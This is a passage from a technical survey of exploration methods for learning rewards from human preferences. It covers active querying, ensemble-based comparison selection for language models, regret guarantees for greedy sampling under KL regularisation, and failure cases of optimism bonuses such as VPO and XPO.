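which is lowest at q = 1/8. The learner asks after eight rounds on average and loses about 3.2 in total compared with knowing B's value from the start. An exact planner would ask at once if there were more than nine rounds and never ask if there were fewer, so its loss would be at most 1.8. Information-directed sampling is less efficient here, but it doesn't need to know how many rounds there will be.

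For the problem they study, Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with 16 options, it grew more like √T. Two learners that stopped exploring after 3,200 or 16,000 rounds often failed to find the best option, and their regret kept growing linearly. The simulation results are averages over only ten random problems, but they agree with the proofs. The Gittins index, an exact method for ordinary bandits, scores each option separately, but the conditions that make it easy to compute do not hold when the learner must also ask about preferences.

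### Questions about behaviour the learner has not shown

A learner can ask about behaviour the robot never shows by choosing routes at random, as in the section on epsilon-greedy exploration, or by choosing the behaviour deliberately. In a 2017 method by Sadigh and colleagues, the learner constructs two hypothetical drives and asks a person which is better, choosing the drives so that the answer will rule out as much of the space of possible rewards as it can. However, Lindner and colleagues found that learners with this objective often got stuck, and Bıyık and colleagues had seen the same problem.

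To construct such a question, the learner needs to know which behaviours are possible. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this distinguishes reward learning from ordinary supervised learning, because the learner must explore its environment to collect anything for people to judge.

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) separate exploring from asking questions. Their algorithm first explores the environment without rewards. It then repeatedly asks a person about the recorded situation and action on which the remaining plausible models of that person disagree most. The person only says whether the action was good or bad, and may sometimes be wrong.

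The number of questions depends on the length of the task and the complexity of the person's judgements, but not on how close to optimal the final policy has to be. This is because every action is either good or bad. If the person answers correctly at least 80% of the time, for example, the learner knows the reward exactly once it can tell whether the probability of "good" is above one half. The guarantee fails for actions on which the person's answers are nearly random, and it covers only what the learner came across while exploring.

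### Choosing comparisons for a language model

A language model can easily generate hypothetical behaviour by writing many responses to the same prompt, only two of which are shown to people. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of choosing the two. One picks a random pair, and another favours responses with a high estimated reward, using a point estimate. The other two use an ensemble of ten reward models. Of these, one picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain, and the other draws two models at random and picks the response each scores highest. They kept the language model fixed and used the learned reward model only to pick the best of 100 responses.

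The random draws from the ensemble worked best. They needed about a tenth of the labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. Choosing the most uncertain comparison worked very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because the learner kept collecting information about responses it could already identify as poor.

A learner with a point estimate can fail to recover from a mistake. On one prompt, the simulated raters preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but after 40,000 questions this learner still predicted that they would prefer the second. The learner that sampled from the ensemble also made this mistake at times, but it remained uncertain enough to keep learning about such responses and ended up with the right answer.

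### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also trained the language model. They started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and used 200,000 different training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback stood in for the human raters. It scored both responses and chose one at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers compared four algorithms.

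| Algorithm | Which model writes the responses | Which two responses the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random samples |
| Periodic | A newly trained model after every 400 batches | Two random samples |
| Online | The current model, which changes after every batch | A random two out of sixteen |
| Information-directed | The current model, which changes after every batch | The two out of sixteen whose comparison is most uncertain |

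Each batch contained 64 prompts, so the periodic algorithm collected 25,600 labels before each new round of training. The online algorithm adjusted both the reward model and the language model after every batch. Earlier algorithms of this type tended to improve and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by changing the training signal for a response from p − 1/2 to p − 1/2 + ε, where p is the predicted probability that the response beats the other one, and ε is a small positive constant. (This ε has nothing to do with epsilon-greedy exploration.)

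The information-directed algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the shared language model. It uses the fixed random networks described in the previous section to keep the members' predictions from agreeing by accident. These additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. For every pair among the sixteen responses, each member predicts the probability that the rater will prefer the first. The algorithm then sends the rater the pair for which these predictions have the highest variance.

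If half the members predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and an answer will show which half is closer to the truth. If all of them predict 0.5, the variance is zero, so the algorithm avoids questions that are merely hard to answer. In one example, the task was to say whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

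Variance is an imperfect proxy for information gain. By the earlier approximation, information gain is about half the variance divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction. A variance of 0.01 therefore means about 0.02 nats when the average prediction is 0.5, but about 0.056 nats when it is 0.9. As a result, the variance rule undervalues questions where the learner expects a particular answer but could be wrong.

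The design uses the ensemble only to choose queries. The language model still learns from a point estimate of the reward, as in the online algorithm. The design therefore keeps something close to a mean-belief policy for acting, and corrects that policy's main weakness by choosing queries separately.

Asghari and colleagues measured how often the simulated rater would prefer each trained model's responses to the starting model's, using 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed algorithm did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as the offline algorithm did with 200,000.

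Only part of this saving comes from choosing better questions. The online algorithm also did much better than the offline one, although it used a point estimate and asked about random pairs. Its advantage comes from getting feedback on the responses of an improving model and from learning after every batch. Choosing questions accounts for the remaining gap between the online and information-directed algorithms. Asghari and colleagues call both contributions enormous and plot the results for all four algorithms, but they do not say how many labels the chosen questions save on their own. The information-directed algorithm's reward model also has a more flexible final layer, but this probably does not explain the gap, because giving the other algorithms the same kind of layer did not improve them.

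The paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each of the two algorithms, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. According to these curves, the information-directed algorithm would do as well with a million labels as the offline algorithm with a billion. That is 5,000 times more labels than the offline algorithm received in the experiment. If one algorithm has a larger b than the other, its projected advantage keeps growing however far the curves are extended, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that both continue in the same way. The tenfold saving is a measurement and deserves much more weight.

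Picking the most uncertain comparison did surprisingly well here, after falling behind in the 2024 experiment. A likely reason is that the language model now improves during training, so fewer of its sixteen responses are too poor to be worth asking about. The ensemble is also ten times larger, and the learner can adjust more of its reward model. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately.

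The main reason for caution is that the rater was simulated. It made its choices using the same formula that the learner assumed, and it also judged the final results. Its mistakes depended only on the difference between the scores it gave the two options. Real people may find the most uncertain comparisons confusing or pay less attention to them, and the tests by Li and colleagues in the previous section suggest that errors on such comparisons can do a lot of harm. An algorithm that seeks out these comparisons could lose more from errors than one that asks at random.

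The algorithm also chooses only between the current model's responses to prompts that someone else supplied. If the prompts leave out a kind of request, or the model never writes a certain kind of answer, the ensemble's uncertainty about it does not affect which queries the algorithm chooses. Asghari and colleagues suggest choosing informative prompts as a next step.

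## Language models: is following the current reward model enough?

A language model does not strictly follow a mean-belief policy, because it samples its responses. RLHF also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference version, so the model keeps some probability on responses that the current reward model rates poorly. If this randomness provides enough exploration, designers can follow the current reward model without the ensembles and chosen comparisons of the previous section.

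### Why every response keeps some probability

Online preference training repeats four steps. The language model writes two responses to a prompt, a person picks the better one, a fitting procedure re-estimates the reward model from all the comparisons so far, and a training algorithm updates the language model. For a single prompt, the last step looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

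where R(a) is the estimated reward of response a and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it was after training on human-written demonstrations. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the responses that π produces. A larger η means a weaker penalty.

The best policy has a simple form. Define

π_R(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(η·R(a)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(η·R(a)) under the reference policy, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for R(a) gives

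R(a) = (1/η) · [log(π_R(a)/π_ref(a)) + log Z],

and substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_R).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_R is the unique best policy. An exponential is never zero, so every response that the reference policy can produce has nonzero probability under π_R.

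In this literature, "greedy sampling" means putting the current reward estimate into the formula for π_R. The learner treats the estimate as correct but still draws responses at random. This is certainty equivalence with a penalty added. The penalty does not depend on the reward, so the earlier argument for the mean still holds, and the best policy once feedback has ended uses the mean reward in the formula.

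How much exploration this provides depends on η. In the two-option example, A is worth 0.6, and B is worth either 1 or 0. Suppose the reference policy picks each option half the time and the learner makes one choice per round.

| η | Chance of B if its estimate is 0.5 | Average wait for B | Chance of B if its estimate is 0 | Average wait for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 2.1 rounds | 0.35 | 2.8 rounds |
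| 10 | 0.27 | 3.7 rounds | 0.0025 | 404 rounds |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 149 rounds | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 11 trillion rounds |

With η = 1 the learner is very unlikely to stall. But even when it knows that B is worth 1, it still picks A 40% of the time and loses an average of 0.16 per round. The usual measure in this field, KL-regularised regret, ignores that loss because it compares the learner's J with the highest possible J. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, caution that a learner with low KL-regularised regret may not have the lowest possible ordinary regret.

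### A guarantee for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is one of N candidates. In each round, their learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a person chooses between them with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner then finds the candidate that makes all the choices so far most probable and uses it to compute the next policy, without adding a bonus for uncertainty.

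The proof rests on a short lemma:

exp(−η) ≤ π_R(a) / π_ref(a) ≤ exp(η).

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(η·R(a)) and its average Z both lie between 1 and exp(η), so their ratio lies between exp(−η) and exp(η). Ordinary bandit learners have no such bound, because they can stop choosing an option altogether.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem limits KL-regularised regret over T rounds to a constant times

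exp(η) · d · log(N·T/δ).

Here d is the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many comparisons in a row can each provide information that the earlier ones did not. The detailed proof has a larger factor, η·exp(2η).

The argument has three steps. First, the loss in each round is at most η times the expected squared error in the estimated reward differences. The error is squared because J is flat at its maximum, so a small mistake in the policy causes very little loss. Second, the lemma limits how far the responses that matter for this error can differ from those the learner has been collecting, and this limit introduces the exponential factor. Third, the squared error on the collected comparisons falls roughly like 1/t, which sums to order log T over T rounds. In an ordinary bandit, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which falls like 1/√t and sums to order √T.

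*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the eluder dimension from the bound. The lemma implies that any two policies the learner might use give each response probabilities that differ by at most a factor of exp(2η). Every earlier comparison is therefore evidence about the responses the current policy favours, however complicated the set of candidates is. The new bound for the same algorithm is a constant times η·exp(2η) · log T · log(N·T/δ).

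### Where the second response comes from

Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so drawing the second response from the reference policy gives the learner a fixed baseline. This can also provide most of the exploration. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses a version in which both responses come from the current policy. A small calculation shows how much the two versions can differ.

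Suppose B is really worth 1, η is 50, and the first comparison is between A and B. A noisily rational person picks A with probability 0.40. If that happens, the best-fitting candidate is the one in which B is worth 0. If both responses come from the current policy, almost every later comparison is then between A and itself, and it takes about 5 trillion rounds on average for B to appear again. If the second response comes from the reference policy instead, B appears in about half the rounds, and the estimate recovers as soon as the person has picked B as often as A.

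The drawback of this safeguard is that half of the responses people see come from a model that may be much worse than the one being trained. Wu and colleagues' regret measures only the learned policy, so it does not include the quality of those responses.

In the paper's simulations, with six possible responses, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with an exploration bonus but improved at a similar rate. This was an easy test because the comparison used η = 1, so every response kept at least 37% of its reference probability.

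### Learning only which response is best

Kang argues that KL-regularised regret sets a harder target than many applications need. It reaches zero only when the learner assigns every response the right probability, but a system that uses the reward model to select an answer needs only the top-ranked response to be correct. He therefore measures "temperature-zero regret", the reward lost by taking the response that the current estimate ranks first. He proves that the expected total of this regret stays below a fixed constant however long the learner runs. The result also covers an exact version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

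The theorem requires the true reward function to be among the candidates (realisability) and the set of candidates to be compact, a technical condition that rules out unbounded rewards. It also requires a margin, meaning that under every candidate and for essentially every prompt, the best response has a higher reward than every other response by at least some fixed amount.

Given the margin, a candidate that ranks the wrong response first must also predict noticeably different answers to some comparisons. The policy keeps sampling every response, so it keeps collecting evidence against such a candidate, and the probability that the candidate still fits best after t rounds is at most a constant multiple of exp(−c·t). The expected loss per round therefore shrinks at least geometrically, so the total expected loss is finite.

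That sum can still be enormous. For pairwise comparisons, c contains the factor exp(−8ηM), where M is the largest amount by which any reward differs from its average under the reference policy. With M = 1, this factor is about 1 in 3,000 when η is 1 and about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ when η is 50. The stalled learner in the example above satisfies all of Kang's conditions and has a finite total loss, but it loses about 2 trillion before B reappears. Kang also proves that the error falls exponentially when all comparisons come from the reference policy, and this bound does not contain that factor. His guarantee for finding the best response is therefore stronger when the data involve no greedy sampling.

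The margin condition is also hard to meet. For his simulation, Kang generated random problems until he found one in which the best of six responses beat the second best by at least 0.2 on each of 20,000 prompts. The 47th problem was the first to qualify. On that problem, with η between 1 and 3, the learner's regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. The theorem does not strictly apply even there, because one of the candidates rates every response equally.

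A language model can write two responses that differ only by a comma, so exact margins are unlikely in practice. Kang suggests interpreting the condition as a restriction to differences that people can notice. This is reasonable in terms of loss, since confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm, but the proof does not cover that case.

### Optimism, and how it can go wrong

The main alternative to greedy sampling is optimism, which treats uncertain options as better than their estimates. In a bandit, the learner can add a bonus that shrinks each time it tries an option. A language model has too many possible responses to count, so methods such as VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation), XPO (exploratory preference optimisation) and SELM (self-exploring language models) build the bonus into training instead. In VPO, the learner picks the reward function r that maximises

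log-likelihood of the answers + α · (best value of J achievable under r).

Among reward functions that explain the answers about equally well, this favours those that give a higher value. Adding a constant to every reward would raise the value without changing how well the rewards explain the answers, so the algorithm measures the value relative to the average reward of a fixed "calibration policy".

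Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that this bonus can prevent the learner from finding the best response. Their β is the strength of the KL penalty, equal to 1/η, and is unrelated to the β that measures a person's reliability. Their example has three responses. The true reward is 1 for a₀ and 0 for a₁ and a₂. The reference policy picks each response with equal probability, the calibration policy mostly picks a₀, and the learner may consider rewards from 0 up to r_max.

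VPO draws both responses from its current policy, which is uniform at the start. With probability (2/3)² = 4/9, neither response in the first round is a₀, so the only answer concerns a₁ and a₂. The bonus now decides what the learner believes about a₀. Since the calibration policy mostly picks a₀, the learner can promise the largest improvement over it by setting the reward of a₀ to 0 and raising the better of the other two to r_max. The next policy then picks a₀ with probability at most

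1 / (2 + exp(r_max/β)).

The learner will probably compare a₁ and a₂ again, and the same thing happens in the following round. The probability of avoiding a₀ throughout the next exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds is at least 1/e. Multiplying this by the 4/9 from the first round gives 4/(9e), or about 0.16. With at least this probability, the policy falls short of the best achievable J by at least 1/2 in every round after the first, up to round exp(r_max/β)/2. The result requires r_max/β to be at least 3. This period lasts about 10 rounds when r_max/β is 3, about 11,000 when it is 10, and about 2.6 × 10²¹ when it is 50.

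The learner in this example knows that it is uncertain about a₀, but it keeps sampling the responses it is comparing with a₀ and never samples a₀ itself. The proof covers every positive α but not greedy sampling, which corresponds to α = 0. Without the bonus, answers about a₁ and a₂ leave the reward of a₀ undetermined, so the next policy depends on the learner's prior or on how its reward model generalises. (The two-option calculation above is a separate argument. There, the person's own answer misleads the learner about B.)

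XPO and SELM are closer to a method that draws the second response from the reference policy. Li and Yan give another example for this design, in which the responses a₀, a₁ and a₂ are worth 0, r_max and r_max − 2. The reference policy picks a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/κ each. Nearly every comparison is then against a₀, which nearly always loses, so the comparisons contain almost no information about whether a₁ or a₂ is better. With probability at least 1/64, the policy remains suboptimal for the smaller of κ and exp(r_max)/2 rounds. The proven lower bound on the loss is only 0.01 per round, but the actual loss is close to 1 when β is small, because the learner chooses a₁ and a₂ equally often.

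This example does not contradict Wu and colleagues, who use the same sampling scheme without a bonus. The example requires r_max to be at least 2, but their rewards never exceed 1.

Li and Yan address this by updating the calibration policy in every round and comparing a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy. Both policies improve, so the comparisons stay relevant. They prove that regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factor, provided the reference policy does not strongly favour responses that people dislike. The exponent is about 0.505 for β = 0.02. But the analysis covers only a single prompt, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of possible responses. A language model has far too many possible responses for such a bound to be useful.

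### How large are the constants?

The positive and negative results are compatible because regret that grows logarithmically can still have a huge constant factor. Li and Yan report that the best β for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, was around 0.01 to 0.02. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, β = 0.02 means η = 50, so exp(η) is about 5 × 10²¹. A bound that large guarantees nothing within any realistic number of comparisons.

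The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 is unrealistic. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it implies that people never prefer one response to another more than 73% of the time. If they prefer a sensible answer to gibberish 99.9% of the time, the rewards must differ by about 7, and dividing by a β of 0.02 gives an exponent of 350. Two plausible answers, however, might differ by only 0.1. The worse one's probability relative to the better one's then falls by a factor of exp(5), or about 150, and it may still appear occasionally. How much a model explores therefore depends on the difference in estimated reward divided by β, and a designer cannot predict it from β alone. These calculations also assume the exact optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

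Wu and colleagues say they do not know whether the exponential factor is a real obstacle or a by-product of the proofs. Some of it has turned out to be avoidable. For general preferences, which need not come from any reward function, their proof contains a term of η³·exp(9η), which Wang and colleagues reduced to η·exp(η) for the same algorithm. But the two-option example shows that the wait itself can be exponential in η when both responses come from the current policy.

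A learner can avoid this loss. Ji and colleagues study a bandit with K options and T rounds in which the learner sees its rewards, and prove that an optimistic method has regret of at most about η·K·(log T)². They also prove that no method can do better in general than a constant times η·K·log T. This applies while η is below about √(T/K), which is 10 for 100 options and 10,000 rounds. When η is larger, and the penalty therefore weaker, regret grows like √(KT), as in an ordinary bandit.

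Wang and colleagues obtain a similar result for comparisons. Their optimistic method has a regret bound proportional to the smaller of η·d and √(d·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and Yan had conjectured that a learner can avoid the exponential factor only if its regret grows faster with T. The newer bound counts against this, at least for rewards between 0 and 1. It also shows that only particular forms of optimism cause the trap.

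Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better bound when exp(2η)·log T is less than d. For T = 5,000 and d = 1,000, this holds when η is below about 2.4. Comparing two upper bounds does not prove which method is better, but a small simulation by Wang and colleagues followed the same pattern. It used direct rewards, three prompts, three responses and values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when η was small or moderate, and the optimistic method overtook it as η grew.

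### Changing the penalty

A designer can also replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the reference policy. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse a broad family of such measures, each defined by a convex function f of the ratio x = π(a)/π_ref(a). The best policy satisfies

f′(x) = η · (R(a) − λ),

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. KL corresponds to f(x) = x·log x. Adding (x − 1)² to this penalises large increases in probability more heavily.

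In the two-option example with η = 50, the added penalty raises the chance of trying B from 0.0067 to 0.12 when B's estimate is 0.5. If the learner wrongly estimates B at 0, the average wait before it tries B falls from 11 trillion rounds to about 200 billion. The penalty helps considerably with small errors but does not solve large ones.

The paper gives two ways to explore under any penalty that meets its conditions. The first adds an optimistic bonus, and its regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. The constant in that regret is smaller when the penalty includes the term added to KL than when it is KL alone. The second does not calculate uncertainty. It favours responses whose probability would change most if the reward estimate were slightly wrong. In at least half the rounds, it compares a response from a policy that favours high estimated reward with one from a policy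 that favours low estimated reward. Once T is large, its final policy falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to 1/T.

Under a KL penalty, the responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to errors are exactly those the greedy policy favours, because the derivative of an exponential is the same exponential. This helps explain why greedy sampling can explore well even though it isn't designed to explore. In simulations with ten responses and two other penalties, the sensitivity-based method did best and greedy sampling was competitive, although the paper proves no guarantee for greedy sampling under these penalties.

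### Tests on real language models

Experiments with real models tend to favour some deliberate exploration, but they rarely isolate its effect. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies general preferences, where the goal of training is a policy that no alternative beats on average. It shows that the standard method, which relies on the randomness of its own policy for exploration, can have regret that is exponential in the KL parameter. The proposed method searches for opposing responses that expose poorly covered parts of the problem. A practical version consistently did better than existing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of computation. The underlying method also adds a term that stabilises training, so better exploration may not account for the whole improvement.

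*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) is better suited to separating the two because it changes only the bonus and keeps the training procedure the same. It compares VPO, XPO, SELM and a new bonus with a version that has no bonus. But it uses a reward model in place of people, and training lasts only three rounds, which is too few to show whether a stall would eventually end.

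These results and the 2026 data-efficiency experiment suggest that greedy sampling is a strong starting point for ordinary prompts and that deliberate exploration can improve on it. In the 2026 experiment, a learner that simply followed its current reward model did much better than offline training. None of these results provides much evidence about rare mistakes, because a model's average test score hardly changes if it stops producing a good kind of answer to a few prompts.

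### Responses the reference policy almost never produces

All of these methods start from what the reference policy can already do. As Kang points out, the KL-regularised policy only reweights responses that the reference policy supports. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, no reward estimate can raise that probability.

A very small probability causes nearly the same problem. Suppose the reference policy produces a brilliant answer once in a trillion attempts. With η = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, even the optimal policy produces it at most 2.7 times in a trillion. With η = 50, the objective allows the answer to become common. If it has reward 1 and all other answers have reward 0.4, the optimal policy gives it 91% of the time. But a greedy learner that also estimates its reward at 0.4 needs about a trillion attempts to produce it once.

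In theory, an optimistic learner could find the unseen answer quickly by adding a bonus to it, but it would have to calculate the bonus for every possible response and reweight its policy exactly. In practice, training uses responses that some model has generated, so the learner can't add the bonus until the answer, or something similar, appears.

Training may still reach the answer gradually if people prefer each step toward it to the previous one. Otherwise someone has to supply the answer, for example by writing a demonstration and retraining the reference model on it.
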